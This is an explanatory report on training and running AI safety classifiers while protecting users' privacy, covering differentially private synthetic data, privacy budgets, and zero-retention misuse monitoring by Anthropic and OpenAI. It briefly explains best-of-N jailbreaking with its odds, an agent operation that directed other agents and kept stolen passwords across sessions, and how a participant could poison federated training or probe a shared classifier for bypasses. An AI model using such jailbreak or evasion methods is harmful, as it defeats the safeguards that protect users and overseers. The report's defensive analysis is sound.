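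A single private text has little influence on an average over 250, and the random choice hides that influence. But every generated token uses some of the privacy budget. With settings that Amin and colleagues found to work well, one of their formulas allows about 87 tokens per batch of 250 texts at ε = 1. The 5,795 flagged conversations in the example would make 23 such batches, enough for about 2,000 tokens, or ten short chats.

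The researchers also run the model on a prompt without private text. If its prediction is close to the private average, they use that prediction instead, which uses none of the privacy budget. This works best for highly structured text such as database records, where as few as 20% of the tokens had to come from the private average. Conversations are less predictable, so a larger share of their tokens would probably have to come from it.

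In one test, a version of GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic after seeing labelled examples in its prompt. It was right 78.7% of the time with 64 synthetic examples made at ε = 1, 84.7% with 64 real examples, and 75.3% with four real examples.

The method performs much worse than private fine-tuning when there is plenty of data, but it can do better when there is very little. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) reports a similar test with synthetic examples based on only about 1,000 news articles. Accuracy was 80.1% with combined predictions and 68.1% with fine-tuning at the same privacy level. The method also produces its first synthetic text within minutes instead of hours, so it suits early experiments.

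### Letting private conversations vote

A third method, Private Evolution, has a model write texts without access to any private data, then uses the private data to choose among them. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text. A separate program converts every private and synthetic text into numbers that represent its meaning. Each private text counts as one vote for the synthetic text closest to it in meaning. The method adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the texts with the most votes and has the model write variations of them. After several rounds, the synthetic texts should resemble the private ones.

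Private Evolution works with any model that takes a prompt and returns text, so a company can use a powerful model without access to its weights. Xie and colleagues compared Private Evolution with private fine-tuning at ε = 1, 2 and 4, using versions of GPT-2 for both. Private Evolution did as well or better in some cases, and its results improved considerably with stronger generators such as GPT-3.5.

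But votes carry less information than training does. Wu (2025), in *Beyond billion-parameter burdens*, found that Private Evolution didn't improve with a larger privacy budget or with more than about 10,000 synthetic examples. Wu's alternative privately fine-tunes a generator with only 140 million weights and uses a noisy count of topics to keep the right mix of subjects. It beat the other methods on four datasets, especially at small values of ε. One dataset contained real chats from Chatbot Arena, where people compare AI models, but the test measured how well a small model trained on the synthetic text predicted the next word of real chats, not whether a classifier could recognise harmful ones.

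The table summarises what each method needs, mostly according to Ponomareva and colleagues.

| | Fine-tuned generator | Combined predictions | Noisy votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its weights | Its scores for each next token | Only the text it writes |
| Suitable amount of private text | Over 10,000 examples | Best for quick experiments | Under 5,000 examples |
| Amount of synthetic text | Unlimited | About 25 examples per 1,000 private ones at ε = 10 | Usually no more than the private text |
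| Private text unlike the model's usual writing | Copes well | Copes moderately | Copes badly |

The 5,795 flagged conversations are more than the amount suited to votes but fewer than the amount suited to fine-tuning. A service with 100 times the traffic would have ample data for fine-tuning.

### Google's on-device safety classifier

*Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, May 2024) describes how Google used private synthetic text to train a safety classifier for a real product, a version of its language model designed for mobile devices. The classifier checks every reply from the model for inappropriate content before the user sees it. Google wanted to train the classifier on examples of unsafe content, but worried that its verdicts might reveal something about the people whose data it had learned from.

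Google therefore fine-tuned a generator on the unsafe content with differential privacy, had it write a synthetic version, and trained the classifier on that. Because the synthetic text was differentially private, the team could also filter it, add to it and mix it with other data to improve the classifier. The approach especially suits a classifier on a phone, since a determined owner may be able to extract its weights.

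Google published no ε or δ for this classifier. It also didn't report the classifier's accuracy, the number of examples, or how a classifier trained on the original content would have compared. It is unclear whether the unsafe content included chats that an earlier classifier had flagged, and whether the guarantee covered each text or each person. Google evidently considered the result good enough for a product, but outsiders can't tell how much protection users got or how much accuracy the classifier lost.

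The main published evidence for the method comes from experiments with reviews and news articles, which are much easier to classify than flagged conversations. Even the smallest of the three datasets had 25,000 film reviews, about half positive and half negative. Flagged conversations are fewer and less evenly split between classes, and they can be far longer. Kurakin and colleagues protected texts of up to 512 tokens. A company could cut long conversations into pieces of that length, but the guarantee would then cover each piece separately, not the whole conversation.

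A small loss of accuracy can also do more damage in a safety classifier. In the Yelp experiment, the error rate rose from 2.4% with real text to 4.5% with synthetic text at ε = 1. If the false positive rate in the example rose by the same proportion, from 0.5% to about 0.94%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 9,400 conversations instead of 4,995. If recall stayed the same, precision would fall from 14% to 8%.

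### Rare violations drown in the noise

Differential privacy also tends to reduce accuracy most for whatever is rare in the training data, an effect that average accuracy hides. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed this with images of handwritten digits. Their training data had about 6,000 examples of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A model trained with DP-SGD at ε of about 6 recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

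Clipping and noise together cause this loss of accuracy on rare examples. A model makes larger errors on a rare kind of example, so the gradients are longer and DP-SGD's clipping shortens them more. In this experiment, a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and the noise could obscure their shortened gradients. When the researchers used only clipping or only noise, the model recognised 93% of the 8s.

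The same problem is worse for flagged conversations. In the earlier example with two forms of violation, only 40 of the 5,795 flagged conversations contained the unfamiliar form, so a random batch of 256 would include fewer than two of them on average. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left only 50 images of the digit 8, their model couldn't learn it at any ε below 10. That model started with no knowledge, while a large language model might recognise an unfamiliar violation from a weak signal, so the experiment may overstate the difficulty. Still, any model will find it hard to learn from 40 conversations if they are few enough to hide among the others.

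Private Evolution can also miss rare violations. If a company runs ten rounds with a total ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the noise in each synthetic text's vote count has a standard deviation of about 12. If all 40 unfamiliar conversations voted for the same text, it would probably survive. But if the model had generated nothing like them, they might spread their votes over 20 loosely similar texts, and two votes each would be too few to distinguish from the noise. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of a model whose first restaurant reviews are about pizza. Repeatedly rephrasing them is unlikely to produce a review of a Chinese restaurant.

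Staff could help by telling the model to write about the unfamiliar form. But if they learned of it by reading flagged conversations, their instruction contains private information that the guarantee doesn't cover. This may be acceptable if the instruction gives a general description, such as "requests disguised as recipes", but less so if it repeats details from someone's chat.

Importance weighting, which counts a violation found in a 1% audit 100 times, also conflicts with DP-SGD. Weighting a gradient before clipping has little effect, because clipping shrinks it again. Weighting it after clipping lets one conversation move the model 100 times as far, so the noise has to be 100 times as large to provide the same privacy.

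Differential privacy can reduce accuracy for small groups of people, just as it can for rare violations. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. The private versions, with ε of about 4 and 9, remained almost perfect on the standard American English tweets but were much less accurate than the ordinary version on the African American English tweets. The researchers had made the task easier by adding an emoji that indicated the sentiment to most of the tweets, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in practice. Still, differential privacy could have a similar effect on safety classifiers, which already make more mistakes in some dialects and languages.

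Later work also found that smaller groups tend to lose more accuracy, with exceptions. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy and fairness, cites studies that found accuracy gaps even when the groups were only slightly unequal in size and the privacy guarantee was loose. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for the underrepresented one. On two census datasets, however, the smaller group didn't always lose more. The complexity of a group's data also seems to matter. A company would therefore have to measure accuracy separately for each language and type of violation, which is difficult when there are few examples.

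### One person, ten conversations

A guarantee that covers each conversation is much weaker for someone who has several in the training set. Suppose a crime novelist has ten flagged conversations there, and the company promises ε = 1 for each. For the novelist, ε can be as high as 10, so the odds can change by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 2.7. In the worst case, δ rises by a factor of about 13,000, so a δ of 1 in 100,000 becomes 13%.

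People with many flagged chats are often those who most need protection, such as novelists, nurses and people who repeatedly talk about suicide. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend guarantees that cover everything a user contributed. A company can do this by training on only one chat per user, or by clipping the combined gradient of all the user's chats. Both options reduce what the classifier can learn from an attacker who tries many versions of the same trick.

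Even then, the company can count only accounts, so for someone with two accounts, ε = 1 becomes 2. People who appear in other users' chats also get a weaker guarantee. If a woman, her sister and a friend each ask a chatbot about threats from the woman's former partner, the same private facts are in three people's data, and ε for those facts is three times as high.

### Adding up the budget over time

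Each retraining on the same data uses more of the privacy budget. If a company retrains every month for a year at ε = 1 and keeps old conversations in the training set, a conversation that is in all twelve sets has a total ε of 12 if the budgets are simply added. More exact accounting can give a much lower total, only about 4 for the same δ of 1 in 100,000 if each retraining has the same privacy loss as adding Gaussian noise once.

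The company can avoid this growth by using each conversation in only one retraining, since the privacy budgets for separate sets of conversations aren't added together. The total would still grow for a user who is flagged every month. The company can also generate private synthetic chats from each month's conversations once and reuse them to train later versions, which uses no more of the privacy budget.

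Developers usually train a model many times to find good settings, and their choice among the results can reveal something about the data, so trial runs also add to the privacy loss. The guarantees that Kurakin and colleagues report cover a single training run of the generator, not this search. Their synthetic text made it possible to choose settings for the classifiers without further privacy loss, and the settings that did well on synthetic text mostly did well on real text.

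The privacy calculation must also include the old classifier, because it flagged the conversations. Suppose Alice's chat was in its training set. Without that chat, the old classifier would have been slightly different and might have flagged different conversations from thousands of other people. Removing Alice's chat could therefore change many entries in the new training set, but differential privacy is defined for a change of exactly one.

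If the company trained the old classifier with differential privacy, that classifier's ε limits everything Alice's chat can influence through it, including the choice of new training data. If Alice also has a chat in the new set, her total privacy loss is at most the sum of the two classifiers' ε values. But if the company trained the old classifier on users' chats without differential privacy, there is no guaranteed limit on what later classifiers could reveal about those chats, however much noise the company adds now. To guarantee privacy for everyone, the company would have to start from a classifier trained either with differential privacy or without users' conversations.

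The rule for selecting conversations also affects the privacy guarantee. The calculation requires that each conversation be selected without regard to the others, and a fixed score threshold does this. If the company instead trains on the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations, removing one lets another in, and the privacy loss can double.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Differential privacy doesn't correct selection bias. A generator trained with differential privacy still has no examples of the 160 unfamiliar violations that the old classifier missed, and the noise may prevent the generator from learning as much from the 40 that the classifier caught.

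Differential privacy doesn't stop feedback loops. It limits the influence of any single wrong label on the classifier, which is a small advantage. But if reviewers wrongly confirm 540 flags on novelists' chats, the mistake is a pattern shared by hundreds of conversations, and differential privacy is designed to let a model learn such patterns.

The guarantee also applies only to the computation's output. It doesn't protect the stored conversations, and reviewers who label flagged chats before training still read them in full.

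A company could reduce this reading by first making private synthetic versions of the flagged conversations and having reviewers label those instead. If the generator copies the mix well, about 14% of the synthetic conversations should be violations, as in the original set. But reviewers would still have to read some real chats to decide whether to ban users or call the police, and the company's computers would still process the originals without the guarantee's protection.

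## Can safety systems learn from conversations the developer cannot read?

Differential privacy limits what a classifier reveals about its training data, but the developer still has to hold the conversations. Many businesses won't allow that, so they use AI models under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider deletes prompts and replies after processing each request. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system that monitors these customers for misuse without letting the developer's staff read the customers' conversations. Such a system can detect violations, but it gives the developer little data for training a better classifier.

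### Why Anthropic started storing business chats

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required all prompts to its "Mythos-class" models, and the models' replies, to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise had zero data retention. The first two such models were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

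One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A classifier that checks each request separately would stop about 297 of the 300, but the attacker would still get an answer. A monitor that can compare the requests is much more likely to recognise the attack.

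Anthropic said in June that its staff could read a stored conversation only if the customer asked in writing or a flag indicated "potential serious harm". It would delete everything after 30 days except material that was part of a safety investigation or that it was legally required to keep. Anthropic has since loosened the wording, so that a flag for "potential harm" is enough for human review and any flagged conversation may be kept longer than 30 days. *Covered Models*, however, still limits the exception to investigations and legal duties. The difference could be large, because in the example of a million conversations the classifier flags 5,795 and the company might investigate far fewer.

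Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under this rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has a well-known reasoning test for AI models, refused to run its verified tests because they would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it too.

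The rule also applied to customers who use Claude through cloud companies. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers on Amazon Bedrock had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive. By November, Amazon had different terms for Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon itself stores the traffic for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review flagged conversations, and that it doesn't share them with the model's maker.

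### Two ways to monitor without reading

On August 19, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that checking one request at a time was no longer enough, but said it could get the context it needed without access to sensitive customer data.

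Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

Anthropic soon moved towards OpenAI's position. On September 1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. EFS reached public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported at the time that businesses could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers.

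Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how EFS works:

1. The customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
2. An automated monitor reads the stored conversations and looks for patterns across them, such as an attack spread over many sessions or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.
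3. If the monitor finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security team collects the report, investigates and decides what to do.

On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitor, so the conversations stay in its environment.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide. OpenAI's system stores fewer conversations:

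1. A classifier checks each request. If it raises a concern, or if the request falls into a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and reply.
2. The system writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer has to keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is.
3. Automated systems examine related records together. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock them.
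4. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity and decides whether to act. The customer gets the full alert.

OpenAI also has a version that keeps the encrypted text on its own servers.

| | EFS | Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations stored | All traffic, for a limited time | Flagged ones and a sample | Flagged ones and a sample |
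| Who can hold the keys | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| What the alert gives the developer's staff | No prompts or replies | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who reads the flagged text | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The amount stored affects what the monitor can find. In the example, EFS would give its monitor all one million conversations, including the 200 violations that the classifier missed. OpenAI's monitor would get the 5,795 flagged conversations and a sample of the rest. If that sample were a random 1%, it would contain about two of the 200 missed violations.

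Neither system is available to everyone on the same terms. As of December, EFS doesn't work on Microsoft's cloud, and businesses that don't qualify for it still have to accept 30-day storage to use Anthropic's most capable models. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models with written notice. It can also impose "Safety Retention" when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, which lets staff read flagged conversations. Images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse go to human reviewers regardless of these terms.

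### What remains exposed

A promise that staff can't read conversations is weaker than a promise that the company's software can't read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* pointed out in September that a monitor has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. Customers therefore have to trust that the monitor sends out only what the company says it does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit at that time. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper.

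Having the customer store the conversations also mostly shifts the risk of theft and lawsuits to the customer. A bank that previously kept no record of its staff's chats may now hold 30 days of them. It would have to protect them from its own employees as well as outsiders, and a court might order it to hand them over.

Another weakness is that the customer may be the one misusing the model. If a criminal has stolen a bank's password, an alert to the bank's security team reaches the right people, but if the company's managers are behind the attack, the alert warns them. Anthropic makes this less likely by limiting EFS to eligible organisations. OpenAI has some further protection because it receives the category and severity itself and can act on them.

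### Detecting misuse without learning from it

Anthropic has promised not to train classifiers on the conversations EFS monitors, according to Pogorelec. It is slightly less explicit about the business chats it stores itself. The company had ruled out using them to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, which could still have allowed training a safety classifier. But it also says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission and never will, which, taken literally, covers classifiers too.

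Even without these promises, the developer would lack the training data. Anthropic notes that people who review flags add value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Under EFS, the customer's staff do this work. Neither company discusses what this means for training, but the design implies that the verdicts that could serve as labels stay with the customer, along with the text they describe.

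Suppose all the conversations in the example came from businesses that use EFS. Their security teams would review 5,795 flags, confirm 800 and dismiss 4,995. Unless they reported the results, Anthropic wouldn't know that only 14% of the flags were correct. It also couldn't train the next classifier to recognise the 4,995 dismissed conversations as harmless, so the businesses could get the same false alarms again.

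The loss may be greatest for the attacks that these systems were built to catch. Pogorelec describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. To train a classifier on such a case, a developer would want the whole sequence of requests, labelled as a sequence rather than message by message. Anthropic can train on flagged consumer chats, but these may contain few similar cases.

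The developer can still improve its classifiers with synthetic conversations, paid testers and consumer data. It can also test a new monitor by having its own staff stage attacks. But it would have to guess how well the results apply to a hospital or a bank whose conversations it has never seen.

### What customers can choose to share

OpenAI lets customers share relevant material to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or help investigate confirmed abuse. Sharing a conversation for an appeal doesn't give OpenAI permission to train on it, because businesses must explicitly opt in to training.

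The conversations customers volunteer would also be a biased sample. A business has good reason to report a false alarm that interrupts its work, but may not want to reveal that an employee tried to write malware. If customers in the example shared 10% of the false alarms and 1% of the violations, the developer would receive about 500 harmless conversations and eight violating ones. Only 1.6% of the shared flags would appear correct, and a classifier trained on these conversations without correction could become too lenient.

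Customers could instead report every verdict without the text. Together with the classifier's scores, the verdicts would let the developer choose a better threshold. Suppose the 2,000 flags with the lowest scores included only 50 violations. Raising the threshold to remove those flags would lower recall from 80% to 75%, but would also eliminate 1,950 false alarms and raise precision from 14% to 20%. The developer still wouldn't know what the 1,950 conversations had in common, so it couldn't teach the classifier to distinguish them from real violations.

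### Sending the classifier to the data

Federated learning lets a developer train a model on text that stays with its owners. It would work like this for a safety classifier:

1. The developer sends the current classifier to each customer.
2. Each customer's computers train it for a short time on the conversations that its own reviewers have labelled.
3. The customer sends back the changes to the classifier's weights, but not the conversations.
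4. The developer averages the changes, updates the classifier and starts again.

If customer *k* has *nₖ* labelled conversations out of a total of *n*, and its training changes the weights by Δₖ, the new weights are

*w*′ = *w* + Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) Δₖ.

A customer with twice as many conversations therefore has twice as much influence.

The changes can reveal private text. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from such changes, most easily when the changes came from only a few examples. A technique called secure aggregation hides each customer's changes from the developer. Suppose one customer's change to a weight is 3 and another's is 5. The customers agree on a secret random number, say 40. The first adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. Neither number reveals the real change, but their sum is 8, which is all the developer needs to calculate the average.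 The finished classifier can still memorise text, so the developer would also have to add the noise that differential privacy requires.

Google has used federated learning for years to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard, Gboard. That task suits federated learning unusually well because the next word a person types is already the correct label. A safety classifier needs someone to label each conversation, and a bank's security team may interpret the rules differently from a hospital's. The developer couldn't read the disputed examples to find out who was right.

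A dishonest customer could also corrupt the training by labeling its own attacks as harmless, and secure aggregation would make its update harder to detect. Every participant would need a copy of the classifier, which an attacker could study at leisure to find requests that get through. A developer could reduce both risks by admitting only trusted customers, though it would then learn less about everyone else.

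### Training inside sealed hardware

A developer could avoid handing out its classifier by training in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and produces a signed fingerprint of the program running there. A customer's key system releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches a program the customer has approved.

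Many customers could send encrypted conversations and labels to one training program sealed inside secure hardware. The program would decrypt them, train the classifier and output only the new weights. The developer would supply the program but never see the conversations, and customers would never see the classifier.

The fingerprint gives customers better evidence than a promise of which program ran, but it doesn't prove that the program protects privacy. For that, they have to trust whoever inspected the program, and they also have to trust the chip's maker. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from sealed environments on Intel and AMD processors. Even a correct program can leak someone's text if the classifier it produces memorises it.

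*Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk about OpenAI's work on safety checks that protect privacy, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the practical challenges. Updates are awkward because any change to the program changes its fingerprint. If customers have to approve each version, a developer can't quickly fix a classifier that has started to miss a new attack, but if they approve updates automatically, the fingerprint protects them much less.

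Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing already use protected hardware to answer AI requests without letting the companies read them. Training a safety classifier is harder to reconcile with privacy than answering requests, because the classifier has to retain something from the conversations it is trained on, while a system that only answers can delete each conversation immediately.

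### Counting errors instead of reading them

A developer may not need to train on private conversations if it can find out what kinds of mistakes its classifier makes. In 2025, Google introduced "provably private insights", a system for finding patterns in private data, and used it to study Recorder, a voice-recording app on its Pixel phones. If users had agreed to take part, their phones encrypted transcripts and sent them to sealed hardware, where a language model sorted each transcript by topic. The system then counted the topics and added noise, and only the noisy totals left the hardware.

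Anthropic's Clio also reports patterns instead of conversations, but Google's method formally limits what the totals can reveal about one person. However, Google's method requires staff to decide in advance what to count, so a new disguise for malware requests won't appear in the totals unless someone asks about it.

A privacy budget of ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 if each conversation adds at most one to a count. If reviewers at many publishers dismissed a total of 600 flags on chats about crime fiction, the developer would see a count very close to 600 and could correct the classifier's error with synthetic examples, without reading the chats.

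Businesses may want protection for everything they contribute, not just for one conversation. If each business could add at most 50 to the count, the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 71. The 600 false alarms would still stand out if no publisher had more than 50 of them, but a group of 40 unfamiliar violations would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

No AI company seems to have announced training a chatbot's safety classifier with federated learning or inside sealed hardware. Google's on-device safety classifier is the closest example, but Google had access to the original unsafe content. Noisy counts are probably easier to introduce, because the developer wouldn't need the text or a classifier trained on it. Under the current terms of EFS, Anthropic couldn't use federated learning or sealed hardware to train a classifier on customers' conversations without asking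 the customers first.
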